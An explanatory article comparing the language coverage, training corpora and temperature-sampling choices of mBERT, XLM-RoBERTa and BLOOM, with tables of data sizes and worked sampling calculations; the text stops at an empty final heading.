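# Language coverage and sampling in mBERT, XLM-RoBERTa and BLOOM, and their effect on what the models know

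## What are mBERT, XLM-RoBERTa and BLOOM?

mBERT, XLM-RoBERTa and BLOOM are multilingual language models: neural networks that learn from text in many languages by predicting missing or upcoming pieces of it. Google released mBERT (short for multilingual BERT) in 2018. Facebook's AI research group followed with XLM-RoBERTa, or XLM-R, in 2019, and BigScience, an open collaboration with hundreds of contributors, released BLOOM in 2022. Anyone can download all three, which is a large part of why researchers have taken them apart so thoroughly.

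mBERT, XLM-RoBERTa and BLOOM are each a single network of fixed size that handles dozens of languages. A model's coverage is the set of languages its builders chose to include and how much text they used from each. All three models were trained on plenty of English text and little Swahili text.

A language model's tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single characters, all from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, which update each vector with information from other tokens. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that control the network's calculations.

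Most of the training is pretraining, which uses unlabelled text. The pretraining mixture is the set of languages in that text and the share drawn from each. A pretrained model can then be used for a task through fine-tuning or prompting. In fine-tuning, a developer changes the model's parameters by training it further on labelled examples of one task, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. In prompting, the user describes the task in words, perhaps with a few solved examples, and the model continues the text with its parameters unchanged. mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa mostly need fine-tuning, while BLOOM can be used either way.

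### Two ways of predicting text

mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa learn by filling in blanks. The method comes from the original English model, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, illustrated with the sentence "my dog is hairy". Suppose training hides the second word. The model receives "my ____ is hairy" and has to give "dog" a high probability, with clues on both sides of the gap. Training picks 15% of tokens for this treatment. Of those, 80% give way to a blank marker, 10% to a random word ("my dog is apple") and 10% stay unchanged, because real text contains no blank markers and the model has to cope with that later.

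BLOOM predicts the next token from the ones before it. For the same sentence, taking each word as one token, it estimates

$$p(\text{my})\cdot p(\text{dog}\mid\text{my})\cdot p(\text{is}\mid\text{my dog})\cdot p(\text{hairy}\mid\text{my dog is})$$

When BLOOM predicts "dog", the only context it has is "my", so many other words are equally plausible. However, it learns to predict every token, while the two masked models predict only about one in seven. BLOOM can also generate text the same way, by repeatedly choosing a next token and appending it. The masked models have no comparably natural way to generate text. They produce vectors, which a small layer added during fine-tuning turns into a label.

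*Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) introduced XLM-RoBERTa in two sizes, a Base model with 12 layers and a larger model with 24. In that paper, "XLM-R" on its own refers to the larger model. *BLOOM* (BigScience Workshop, 2024) described the BLOOM model, which has more than 300 times as many parameters as the larger XLM-RoBERTa model.

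| | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Google | Facebook AI | BigScience |
| Released | November 2018 | November 2019 | July 2022 |
| Parameters | 172–179 million | 270 million (Base), 550 million (larger) | 176 billion |
| Objective | masked words, plus judging whether two sentences are consecutive | masked words | next token |
| Languages | 102 (uncased), 104 (cased) | 100 | 46, plus 13 programming languages |
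| Corpus | Wikipedia | CC-100, filtered web pages | ROOTS, a collection of 498 datasets |
| Vocabulary | 110,000–120,000 | 250,000 | about 250,000 |

The mBERT column has ranges because Google released two versions of the model within a month. The first is uncased, meaning its preprocessing lowercases text and strips accents, which loses information in languages where accents distinguish words. The second, which Google recommended, keeps the text as written and adds Thai and Mongolian.

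People confuse the two releases of mBERT. The second release's page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, is titled *BERT multilingual base model (cased)* but states that the texts are lowercased, which is true only of the first release. The results table of Conneau and colleagues labels mBERT a 102-language model, but its XNLI scores for mBERT are identical to those that Wu and Dredze (2019) obtained with the cased release in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*. The label matters because the table includes Thai, which the first release doesn't cover.

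The two papers also disagree about mBERT's size, and here the vocabulary accounts for most of the gap. Conneau and colleagues approximate the parameter count of such a model as

$$4LH^2 + 2LHF + VH$$

with *L* layers, vectors of length *H*, an inner width *F* and a vocabulary of *V* tokens. For mBERT (*L* = 12, *H* = 768, *F* = 3,072) the first two terms come to 85 million. The last term is 84 million with a vocabulary of 110,000 and 92 million with 120,000. So about half of mBERT is a table holding one vector per token. XLM-RoBERTa Base has layers of exactly the same size as mBERT's, and practically all of its extra parameters sit in its longer vocabulary.

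### Transfer without translations

mBERT was interesting because it was capable of cross-lingual transfer, which means doing a task in one language after learning it in another. For example, a developer fine-tunes the model on labelled English examples, then runs it on Swahili text. The transfer is zero-shot if the developer used no labelled Swahili. Transfer works only if the model turns Swahili sentences into vectors that the final layer, trained on English, can use.

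XNLI, the Cross-lingual Natural Language Inference test, is the usual benchmark. Each item has two sentences, and the model decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The dog is asleep on the sofa" implies "An animal is resting", contradicts "The dog is chasing a cat", and neither implies nor contradicts "The dog is old". Random guessing scores 33.3%. To build the test, Conneau, Rinott and colleagues (*XNLI*, 2018) collected 7,500 English pairs from ten text sources and had professionals translate them. Seven of the test's 15 languages are European (Bulgarian, English, French, German, Greek, Russian and Spanish), and the other eight are Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Swahili, Thai, Turkish, Urdu and Vietnamese.

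All 15 languages therefore have the same questions, so their scores are comparable. But the labels come from the English originals, so if a translation blurs the relation between the two sentences, the resulting errors count against the model. *XNLI 2.0* (2023) criticised the corpus for such flaws and examined how better translation would affect the results.

Earlier systems used a bilingual dictionary or sentences paired with their translations to transfer what they learned in one language to another. Google trained mBERT without either, on separate Wikipedias with no markers to identify the language of a passage. The training objective does not explicitly reward giving a sentence and its translation similar vectors.

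mBERT can apply what it learns in one language to another, even when the two use different scripts. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) fine-tuned mBERT to tag parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) in Urdu, then tested it on Hindi. The languages are closely related, but Urdu uses the Arabic script and Hindi uses Devanagari, so the model saw no tagged words in Devanagari during fine-tuning. It tagged 91.1% of Hindi words correctly, compared with 97.1% after fine-tuning on Hindi itself.

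The English-only BERT served as a control on the task of picking out names of people and places. It scored near zero when the two languages had different scripts. mBERT scored between 40 and 70 F1 (a 100-point scale that combines precision and recall), even for language pairs with almost no tokens in common.

Pires and colleagues also tested the vectors directly, without fine-tuning. They took 5,000 sentence pairs, averaged the difference from each English vector to its German counterpart, and added that average to every English vector. In all but the lowest layers, the nearest German vector then belonged to the correct translation more than half the time.

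Transfer varied widely between language pairs. From English to Japanese, tagging accuracy was 49.4%. Pires and colleagues suspected that word order was a cause. Among languages that put the verb between subject and object, as English does, average accuracy was 81.6%, but it fell to 66.5% when the target language put the verb last. Matching word order made little difference for models fine-tuned on verb-last languages, which scored about the same on other verb-last languages (64.2%) as on the rest (64.0%).

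mBERT's pretraining included Hindi in Devanagari but not in Latin letters, and it was much less accurate on sentences mixing Hindi and English when the Hindi was spelled in Latin letters. After fine-tuning on ordinary Hindi and English, it tagged parts of speech correctly for 86.6% of words when the Hindi was in Devanagari, but for only 50.4% when the same Hindi words were in Latin letters.

Wu and Dredze extended the test to five tasks and 39 languages. On XNLI, mBERT averaged 66.3% after fine-tuning in English, slightly ahead of an older system trained on translated sentences (65.6%) and behind a newer one also trained on them (70.2%). They also found that a simple classifier could identify the language of a passage from mBERT's vectors with about 96% accuracy at every layer they tested. The vectors therefore retain information about which language a passage is in, even though what mBERT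 learns in English transfers to other languages.

### Shared words or shared layers?

Numbers, web addresses and names such as "DNA" appear in many languages' Wikipedias, and each has the same vector in mBERT regardless of language. Pires and colleagues proposed that these shared tokens act as anchors, pulling the words around them into the same region until whole languages line up. Wu and Dredze found correlations that seemed to support this. In four of five tasks (all except XNLI), mBERT transferred better to languages that shared more tokens with the English training data.

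But languages that share words tend to share grammar too, so a correlation across existing languages can't separate their effects. To avoid this problem, K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, created an artificial language, Fake-English, by shifting every character of English Wikipedia by a large constant in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters. Fake-English has the grammar, word frequencies and content of English but shares no characters with any other language. They pretrained small two-language models, some with real English and some with Fake-English.

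Transfer largely survived without anchors, which suggests that it does not depend mainly on them. On XNLI it fell by 1.4 points for Spanish, 0.7 for Russian and 0.5 for Hindi. On name recognition, only the drop for Russian was statistically significant.

Disturbing word order did much more damage. When K and colleagues randomly swapped words within sentences during pretraining, the heaviest setting reduced Hindi scores from 59.6% to 43.1% on XNLI and from 62.9 to 2.9 on name recognition. They read this as evidence that transfer relies on similar structure. This evidence is somewhat weaker than the Fake-English result, because scrambled text is itself harder to learn from. Depth also mattered. With the total number of parameters held roughly constant, a one-layer model scored 45.0% on Russian and a 24-layer model scored 67.6%.

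At about the same time, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, removed the anchors in a different way, by attaching a language label to every word in the vocabulary. The average cost on XNLI was again about one point. They then went after the network itself. In an eight-layer model they gave each language its own private copy of the lower layers, leaving only the upper ones in common:

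| What the two languages share | French | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 73.6 | 68.7 | 68.3 |
| All layers, but no vocabulary | 72.1 | 67.5 | 67.7 |
| The top five layers and the token vectors | 72.4 | 65.0 | 63.1 |
| The top two layers only | 51.6 | 35.8 | 34.4 |

These are XNLI accuracies after fine-tuning in English. With only two shared layers, accuracy in Russian and Chinese is about at chance. Wu and colleagues describe transfer in that condition as random, which is too strong for French, where accuracy is still 18 points above chance.

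"Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models" proposes that models trained separately on different languages learn similarly structured representations. It reports that the vectors of separate single-language BERTs could be aligned fairly well with only a rotation. A network that has to store several languages in the same layers can then save space by overlapping their representations. On this account, transfer between languages is partly a by-product of limited space.

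Shared tokens are therefore not necessary, though they still help a little. When Wu and colleagues added more of them by replacing some words with dictionary translations, the score for Chinese rose by almost four points. The question was still unsettled in 2023, when *Towards a Common Understanding of Contributing Factors for Cross-Lingual Transfer* listed studies on both sides and noted that in some of them, the language pairs with little shared vocabulary probably also differed in word order.

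The controlled experiments used only two languages at a time, and even the smallest, Hindi, had a whole Wikipedia of text. Their results may not apply to a language like Swahili, which has less text and shares a model with about a hundred others. *What makes multilingual BERT multilingual?* (2020) found that mBERT's cross-lingual ability also requires a large enough amount of training data, so shared layers alone are not enough.

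### Where the models stand in late 2026

XLM-RoBERTa overtook mBERT within a year. Conneau and colleagues reported 80.9% on XNLI for the larger version of XLM-RoBERTa, against 66.3% for mBERT. But mBERT is still widely downloaded. In March 2026 Hugging Face showed 3.77 million downloads for the cased version and 4.67 million for the uncased one, apparently monthly figures. Automated jobs that repeatedly fetch the same file inflate these counts, so they reflect how many systems have mBERT built in more than how many people choose it today.

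Researchers still use mBERT as a starting point and a baseline. *Multilingual BERT language model for medical tasks* (2025) adapted it to medical text and tested how well the adapted model transferred between languages. Researchers also still use XNLI, which *Myanmar XNLI* (2025) extended to Burmese.

There are now stronger open models for new work. mmBERT, which a group at Johns Hopkins University released in 2025, is a masked model like mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, pretrained on text in more than 1,800 languages. It beats XLM-RoBERTa on standard classification and search tests. The newer model closest to BLOOM in its aims is Apertus, a next-token model that Swiss public institutions released in 2025 with openly documented training data. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, less than half as many as BLOOM, and its pretraining text covers more than a thousand languages.

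## Which languages did each model see, and how much of each?

Google chose mBERT's languages by the size of their Wikipedias. Facebook started from a similar list for XLM-RoBERTa but took its text from the wider web. BigScience added languages to BLOOM's corpus when their speakers were willing to help build it. These rules left some odd gaps, such as the lack of a German section in BLOOM's corpus and of Yoruba in XLM-RoBERTa's. All three corpora include Swahili, but XLM-RoBERTa's has about seven times as much as BLOOM's.

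### Three selection rules

Google built mBERT's training data from every article in the 100 largest Wikipedias, leaving out user and talk pages. The public list it used ranks Wikipedias by number of articles, which is a poor guide to how many people speak a language. So mBERT covers Ido and Volapük, two constructed languages, and Piedmontese and Lombard from northern Italy, but not Hausa, Amharic or Zulu, which each have more than ten million speakers. Wikipedia is also a small source, with about 80 GB of plain text across all of mBERT's languages, according to *Multilingual Data Stats* (2020), a blog post comparing multilingual corpora.

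For XLM-RoBERTa, Conneau and colleagues kept 88 of the 100 Wikipedia languages of an earlier model and replaced the others with ones they considered more commonly used, such as Hindi in Latin letters. Their text came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives large parts of the web in separate crawls. They used one crawl for English and twelve for every other language. Classifiers sorted the pages by language, and a language model trained for each language then filtered out poor pages. The resulting corpus, CC-100, is roughly 30 times the size of mBERT's. It has 100 sections but 93 languages, because five South Asian languages appear a second time in Latin letters, and Chinese and Burmese have two sections each.

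Limiting English to one crawl greatly reduced its share of CC-100. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) processed almost 100 crawls from Common Crawl and found that about 40% of the documents were in English. In CC-100, English accounts for only 12.6% of the bytes. Russian has nearly as much text in CC-100 (278.0 GiB) as English (300.8 GiB), and Indonesian and Vietnamese each have more than twice as much as German.

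BigScience began with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and recruited fluent speakers. On the advice of language communities, it then broadened the selection from Swahili to the Niger-Congo family, which includes most languages of sub-Saharan Africa, and from Hindi and Urdu to a group of South Asian languages. After that, any three participants fluent in another language could add it if they committed to choosing sources and guiding the processing. According to *BLOOM*, the aim was to avoid the errors common when developers rely on automatic language identification and nobody involved knows the language.

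Although a language needed only three people, German, Russian, Japanese, Korean, Italian and Turkish are missing from BLOOM's list. None is short of text, so presumably no group took them on. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) confirms that the choice of languages depended mainly on which communities took part. Basque, which has far fewer speakers than German, is on the list, and two of Laurençon's co-authors work at the University of the Basque Country. BLOOM also covers 19 African languages that neither mBERT nor XLM-RoBERTa included, among them Igbo, Zulu, Wolof and Kinyarwanda.

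### Four languages in three corpora

The table shows how much English, German, Swahili and Yoruba text each of the three corpora contains. The Wikipedia figures in the first column come from *Are All Languages Created Equal in Multilingual BERT?* (Wu and Dredze, 2020), which measured compressed archive files and grouped most languages into size ranges. The other two columns give sizes for uncompressed text (1 GiB is about 1.07 GB), so they are not comparable with the first.

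| | Wikipedia (mBERT) | CC-100 (XLM-RoBERTa) | ROOTS (BLOOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15.5 GB | 300.8 GiB (12.6%) | 485 GB (30.03%) |
| German | 2.8–5.7 GB | 66.6 GiB (2.8%) | none |
| Swahili | 22–44 MB | 1.6 GiB (0.07%) | 236 MB (0.015%) |
| Yoruba | 10 MB | none | 90 MB (0.006%) |

"None" means that the builders did not deliberately include the language, though the corpus may still contain some text in it. The percentages are each language's share of the corpus as collected. During training, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa were shown languages with small shares more often than those shares imply.

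CC-100 has about 190 times as much English as Swahili, Wikipedia has between 350 and 700 times as much, and ROOTS has about 2,050 times as much. The ratio of English to Yoruba is about 1,550 in Wikipedia and 5,400 in ROOTS. Although BigScience made the most deliberate effort to include African languages, its corpus, ROOTS, has the highest ratio of English to Swahili of the three, and a higher ratio of English to Yoruba than Wikipedia.

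The absolute amount of text matters too. Conneau and colleagues found that a model like BERT usually needs at least a few hundred MiB to learn a language. Swahili's Wikipedia has far less than that, while CC-100 has 1.6 GiB of Swahili. When they trained a BERT on Swahili alone, it scored 60.1% on XNLI with Wikipedia text, about the same as a network with no pretraining, and 70.8% with web text. Mongolian gained even more text than Swahili. Wu and Dredze report 6 million Mongolian tokens in Wikipedia and 248 million in CC-100.

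Some languages in CC-100 are still below the threshold. Ten of its languages, including Javanese, Malagasy, Oromo and Xhosa, have 0.2 GiB or less. In ROOTS, Swahili is about at the threshold and Yoruba is below it. A multilingual model can do better in such a language than the threshold suggests, because it also learns from related languages, but it sees few examples of words and facts that appear only in that language.

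### Why does ROOTS have so little African text?

Simplified Chinese has the second-largest share of ROOTS after English, at 16.16%, and French is third at 12.9%. Spanish has about 11%, and Portuguese and Arabic have just under 5% each. Programming code makes up about 11%. The 21 Niger-Congo languages total about 0.4 GB, less than a thousandth of the English text, and Swahili and Yoruba account for three quarters of that 0.4 GB.

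The 19 African languages that were new to this group of models have about 94 MB of text between them. Chitumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, has 170,360 bytes, roughly the text of a hundred-page book. BLOOM's 46 languages therefore include some that it had almost no chance to learn.

Much of this is due to how BigScience assembled the corpus. Participants picked the sources for about 62% of ROOTS by hand. They ran hackathons with groups such as Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, and catalogued 252 sources, with at least 21 for each language or language group. They also suggested websites, and the team extracted text from 539 of them using Common Crawl archives.

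The other 38% is web text from OSCAR, a public corpus built from Common Crawl. BigScience added it partly because comparable models relied heavily on web text, and partly because the hand-picked sources supplied only about two-thirds of the text needed to make good use of the project's computing budget. BigScience used OSCAR text for only 13 languages, none of them Niger-Congo: Arabic, Basque, Bengali, Catalan, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish, Urdu and Vietnamese.

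BigScience used OSCAR only for languages in which native speakers had set every filter cutoff, so the availability of these speakers limited which languages it could take from OSCAR. For each language, they decided how much repetition, how many special characters and how many flagged words a page could contain before the software removed it. Another filter removed pages with too few grammatical words such as "the" and "of", because such pages are often lists of search terms. A sensible cutoff for English would be wrong for a language that expresses the same grammar with word endings. The filters removed 5.2% of the Basque documents and 48.8% of the Bengali ones, so using the same cutoffs for every language would have been risky.

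To solve this problem, BigScience would have needed to search more web crawls as well as recruit more volunteers who spoke these languages. In its audit of OSCAR's 2018 release, *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) lists 40,066 lines of Swahili, about 8 MB, and 64 lines of Yoruba. ROOTS used a 2021 release, which may have had more, but OSCAR probably could not have supplied much text in either language. Conneau and colleagues, by contrast, had collected 1.6 GiB of Swahili from twelve crawls.

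A language could be reasonably well covered without bulk web text. Tamil received none from OSCAR but has 8.0 GB in ROOTS, more than 30 times as much as Swahili. The catalogue set a minimum number of sources for every language group, but no minimum amount of text.

### Reading the published sizes

Some of the published figures are wrong. The CC-100 table lists Ukrainian at 84.6 GiB but only 6.5 million tokens, or about 14,000 bytes per token, when the table's median is about 8. That token count would place Ukrainian between Assamese and Oromo, two of the smallest languages in the corpus. *Multilingual Data Stats* reports that XLM-RoBERTa's developers confirmed the Ukrainian and Swedish figures as typos.

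Ukrainian probably has 6.5 billion tokens, which would give it 14 bytes per token, close to the 13 for Russian. The table lists Swedish with 77.8 million tokens and 12.1 GiB, but the two numbers are probably swapped. With 12.1 billion tokens and 77.8 GiB, Swedish would have about 7 bytes per token, similar to Danish and Norwegian. If so, CC-100 has more than six times as much Swedish as its table indicates.

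Even correct token counts can be misleading for Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which don't put spaces between words, because the developers counted tokens without first splitting the text into words. Japanese therefore appears with only 530 million tokens in 69.3 GiB. Slovenian has more tokens in about a seventh as much data, but only because its text has spaces between words.

Bytes are a better guide, but they overstate some languages' shares. The standard encoding uses one byte for most Latin letters, two for Cyrillic and three for Devanagari, so the same sentence takes up more space in Hindi than in English. Hindi makes up 1.5% of ROOTS by bytes, but its share is listed as 0.7% on BLOOM's Hugging Face model card. Chitumbuka's share is smaller by bytes (0.00001%) than on the card (0.00002%). Both differences would make sense if the card counts tokens, because BLOOM's tokenizer probably splits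 text in a rare language into shorter pieces.

### How much of the text is usable?

A corpus can list a language but contain very little of it. Kreutzer and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers to check samples from 205 corpora, each covering one language or language pair, in five public collections. The volunteers usually read 100 lines per corpus and marked each line as acceptable, in the wrong language, or not language at all. For translated sentence pairs, they also marked mistranslations. In 87 corpora, less than half of the sample was usable, and in 15 of those, none of it was.

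These totals make ordinary web text look worse than it is. Of the 87 poor corpora, 67 consist of translated pairs, which can fail because the translation is wrong even when both sentences are fluent. In the other two collections, OSCAR and mC4, which contain ordinary text, 20 of the 99 audited corpora fell below half. OSCAR's seven corpora with no usable text had only 1 to 86 lines each. The auditors deliberately included the smallest corpora, so the failure rate does not apply to a typical language.

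Still, the problem is worst in languages that already have little text. In mC4, the auditors found 92.7% of lines acceptable when they weighted languages by size, but only 72.4% when they weighted them equally. A developer who checks only the size-weighted average is mostly checking English, Russian and Spanish. Much of the text labelled Shona was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labelled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana.

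Kreutzer and colleagues also compared their results for 21 languages with the quality of a translation model trained on similar data. Translation quality had a correlation of 0.66 with the amount of text and 0.44 with the share of acceptable text. Its correlation with the product of the two, which estimates the number of good sentences, was 0.73. With so few languages, the improvement over size alone is suggestive at most, but it supports treating quality as part of coverage.

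The audit did not include CC-100, Wikipedia or the OSCAR release in ROOTS. In the older OSCAR release, the Basque, Catalan, Chinese and French samples were all at least 99% acceptable, so the web text that BigScience used for those languages was probably sound even before BigScience filtered it. The quality of CC-100 is less certain, because it includes many small languages and relies on automatic identification for all of them. Its five sections of romanized text call for particular caution, because the audit found such text especially poor in other datasets. Only 13% of mC4's romanized Japanese was acceptable, and the rest included Spanish, French and English.

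Automatic identification fails on small languages because mislabeled pages from a larger language can outnumber the correct ones. Suppose a crawl contains a million pages in a large language and 100 in a small relative of it. If a classifier mislabels one in a thousand of the large language's pages as the small language, it adds 1,000 wrong pages to the 100 right ones, and 91% of the small language's corpus is in the wrong language. Penedo and colleagues report contamination above 90% in some real cases.

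Raising the classifier's confidence threshold helps, but the best threshold varies by language. CC-100's developers required 50% confidence for every language. With a newer classifier, Penedo and colleagues got the best models from thresholds above 80% for Arabic and Russian but around 30% for Swahili. Even that lower threshold removed almost 65% of the Swahili documents.

A program called Lsjbot wrote most of the Wikipedia articles in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, by inserting facts about places and species into sentence templates. Cebuano's compressed archive is between 1.4 and 2.8 GB, in the same range as those of Italian, Japanese and Chinese, and dozens of times larger than Swahili's. Repetitive text compresses well, so the gap with Swahili is probably wider before compression. mBERT therefore saw a lot of Cebuano but little variety in it. Cebuano would count as a high-resource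 language if coverage were measured by size alone.

### Open corpora in 2025 and 2026

Developers can now download far more multilingual text than the builders of these three models had. FineWeb2 (Penedo and colleagues, June 2025) contains 20 TB of text in languages other than English, about nine times as much as CC-100. In tests on 14 languages, small models trained on one language at a time did better with FineWeb2 than with earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of them. CC-100 was one of the corpora compared, but it had too little Hindi, Telugu or Swahili for a training run of 30 billion tokens without excessive repetition.

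HPLT, a European academic project, has grown even faster. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) introduced its second version in March, with 193 languages and about 8 trillion tokens. In November, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues described a newer version in *HPLT 3.0* (2025). It had about 30 trillion tokens and was probably the largest open multilingual corpus at the time. They planned to report on a larger one in 2026, using another 3 petabytes of archived web pages.

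Oepen and colleagues also compared the balance of several corpora, counting them all with the same tokenizer. One was Google's MADLAD-400, an audited collection in 419 languages drawn from crawls up to August 2022, according to AllenAI's *MADLAD 400* page on Hugging Face. For the comparison, they combined FineWeb2 with its English counterpart, FineWeb.

| Corpus | English tokens | Other tokens | English share |
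|---|---|---|---|
| MADLAD-400 | 1.7 trillion | 2.7 trillion | 38% |
| HPLT 2.0 | 3.9 trillion | 7.2 trillion | 35% |
| FineWeb and FineWeb2 | 17 trillion | 4.9 trillion | 78% |
| HPLT 3.0 | 16 trillion | 13 trillion | 55% |

The amount of text in other languages nearly doubled between HPLT 2.0 and HPLT 3.0, but English quadrupled, so English makes up a larger share of the newer corpus. CC-100, from 2019, has a lower English share than any of these, at 12.6%, though that figure is measured in bytes rather than tokens. The amount of text also varies widely among the other languages. HPLT 3.0 has 658 billion tokens of Spanish and 3.2 billion of Basque, a ratio of about 200 to 1.

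The number of languages in a corpus can also be misleading. FineWeb2 has 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 203 of them have at least 10,000 documents, and 642 have 100 or fewer. In 70% of the combinations, more than half the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Oepen and colleagues found a similar pattern in HPLT 3.0, where Bible sites supply more than half the documents in up to 25 languages, many of them African. A model can learn grammar and common words from such text, but little about local politics, medicine or everyday life.

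Native or fluent speakers checked between 50 and 1,000 documents from HPLT 3.0 in each of 23 languages. They estimated that 4–11% of the Yoruba documents were in the wrong language and that 7–16% contained debris such as menus or cut-off text. The wrong-language share was 66–75% for Bosnian, mostly Serbian text, and 19–31% for Asturian, a close relative of Spanish. Judgements of whether text reads naturally were much less reliable. For example, one Czech reader marked 34% of documents as unnatural, while another marked 1%.

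## How does temperature sampling give small languages more weight?

English has hundreds of times as much text as Swahili in Wikipedia and CC-100, so a single training pass through either corpus would include very little Swahili. Google and Facebook narrowed the gap for mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa with temperature sampling, which draws text from small languages at a higher rate than their share of the corpus. This sampling adds no new text, so the extra Swahili comes from repeating the same pages.

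Google was trying to avoid two opposite problems with mBERT. The languages compete to some extent for a fixed number of parameters, so the model might represent a language with little text poorly. But giving every language equal training time would mean thousands of passes over a tiny Wikipedia, and the model might then overfit, memorising particular articles instead of learning how the language works. Google used a single number to set the balance between these problems.

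### The formula

Let $n_i$ be the amount of text in language *i*. Before training, the developer picks a sampling exponent α, normally between 0 and 1. Each time training needs more text, the software picks language *i* with probability

$$p_i=\frac{n_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j n_j^{\alpha}}$$

The sum runs over all the languages, so the probabilities add up to one. The *n*'s can be amounts of text or shares of the corpus with the same result, because dividing them all by the same total scales the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor.

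With α = 1, each language keeps its share of the corpus, and these shares are called the natural distribution. With α = 0, every $n_i^{\alpha}$ equals 1, so each of 100 languages gets exactly 1% of the training, whether it has 300 GiB of text or 0.1 GiB. Values in between divide training more evenly than the corpus does, but not equally.

Translation researchers usually write the same rule with a sampling temperature *T*, making $p_i$ proportional to $n_i^{1/T}$. A temperature of 1 leaves the languages' shares unchanged, and a higher one makes them more equal. Since T = 1/α, an exponent of 0.7 corresponds to a temperature of about 1.4, and 0.3 to about 3.3. This temperature is different from the setting that controls how random a chatbot's replies are.

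### English against Swahili

To compare two languages, *a* and *b*, divide one probability by the other. The denominators are the same and cancel:

$$\frac{p_a}{p_b}=\left(\frac{n_a}{n_b}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The other languages in the mixture have no effect on this ratio.

The amount of repetition follows from the same formula. If training draws an amount *D* of text in total, language *i* supplies $Dp_i$ of it. The corpus holds only $n_i$, so the model makes $Dp_i/n_i$ passes over that language. If *a* is the larger language, the model goes over *b* more often by a factor of

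$$\frac{p_b/n_b}{p_a/n_a}=\left(\frac{n_a}{n_b}\right)^{1-\alpha}$$

CC-100 has 300.8 GiB of English and 1.6 GiB of Swahili, a ratio of 188.

| α | T | English drawn per unit of Swahili | Times each Swahili text appears per appearance of an English one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 188 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 39 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 39 |
| 0 | unlimited | 1 | 188 |

The last two columns always multiply to 188, so any narrowing of the gap has to come from an equal amount of extra repetition. (That is also why 39 and 4.8 each appear twice: 0.7 and 0.3 add up to 1.)

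These figures use gigabytes in place of the number of sentences in each language, which Conneau and colleagues used to set XLM-RoBERTa's sampling rates but did not publish. The substitution probably matters little. With the published token counts, the ratio of English to Swahili is 202 rather than 188, and an exponent of 0.3 reduces it to 4.9 rather than 4.8. A small exponent shrinks measurement errors along with real differences. Even if bytes overstated a language's size by a factor of two, as they might for Hindi, its weight relative to other languages would be only 23% too high.

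### A mixture of four languages

A language's sampling probability depends on every language in the mixture, so the two-language ratios aren't enough to calculate it. For example, a mixture could contain only English, German, Urdu and Swahili, in the amounts found in CC-100. With α = 0.3, those amounts raised to the power α are 5.54, 3.52, 1.69 and 1.15, which add up to 11.90. Swahili's probability is therefore 1.15/11.90, or 9.7%.

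| | Text | α = 1 | α = 0.7 | α = 0.3 | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 300.8 GiB | 80.3% | 69.6% | 46.5% | 25% |
| German | 66.6 GiB | 17.8% | 24.2% | 29.6% | 25% |
| Urdu | 5.7 GiB | 1.5% | 4.3% | 14.2% | 25% |
| Swahili | 1.6 GiB | 0.4% | 1.8% | 9.7% | 25% |

Suppose training draws 374.7 GiB of text, the total for the four languages. With α = 1, it uses all the text once. With α = 0.3, it uses only 58% of the English text but makes 1.7 passes over the German, 9 over the Urdu and 23 over the Swahili.

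German is a large language by most standards, but smoothing raises its share in this example because English is so much larger. In the full CC-100 corpus, which includes many languages smaller than German, the same exponent lowers German's share from 2.8% to about 1.9%. By the published sizes, the 22 CC-100 sections larger than about 38 GiB lose share and the other 78 gain.

Across all 100 sections of CC-100, α = 0.3 cuts English's share of training from 12.6% to about 3% and raises Swahili's from 0.07% to about 0.6%. The smallest sections gain the most relative to their size. The 32 sections with less than 1 GiB of text each make up about half a percent of the corpus in total, but after smoothing they get about 12% of the training, four times as much as English.

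### What the three models used

Google used an exponent of 0.7 for mBERT and applied the same weights when it built the vocabulary. In Google's example, English was 1,000 times as frequent as Icelandic before smoothing and 100 times as frequent afterwards. Raising 1,000 to the power of 0.7 gives about 126, so Google was presumably rounding.

Facebook had already applied the rule in XLM, XLM-RoBERTa's predecessor. Conneau and colleagues kept XLM's formula but changed the exponent to 0.3 after trying several values on a model trained on Wikipedia.

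BigScience appears to have left the natural distribution alone for BLOOM, which amounts to an exponent of 1.

| | Exponent | English to Swahili in the corpus | English to Swahili in training | Extra repetition of Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 0.7 | 350–700 | 60–100 | 6–7 times |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.3 | 188 | 4.8 | 39 times |
| BLOOM | apparently 1 | 2,050 | about 2,050 | none |

The mBERT figures are rougher than the others because they are based on compressed archive sizes. Even so, the language mixes used in training differ far more than the corpora do. The ratio of English to Swahili is about 11 times as high in ROOTS as in CC-100, but over 400 times as high in BLOOM's training as in XLM-RoBERTa's.

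### How much repetition is that?

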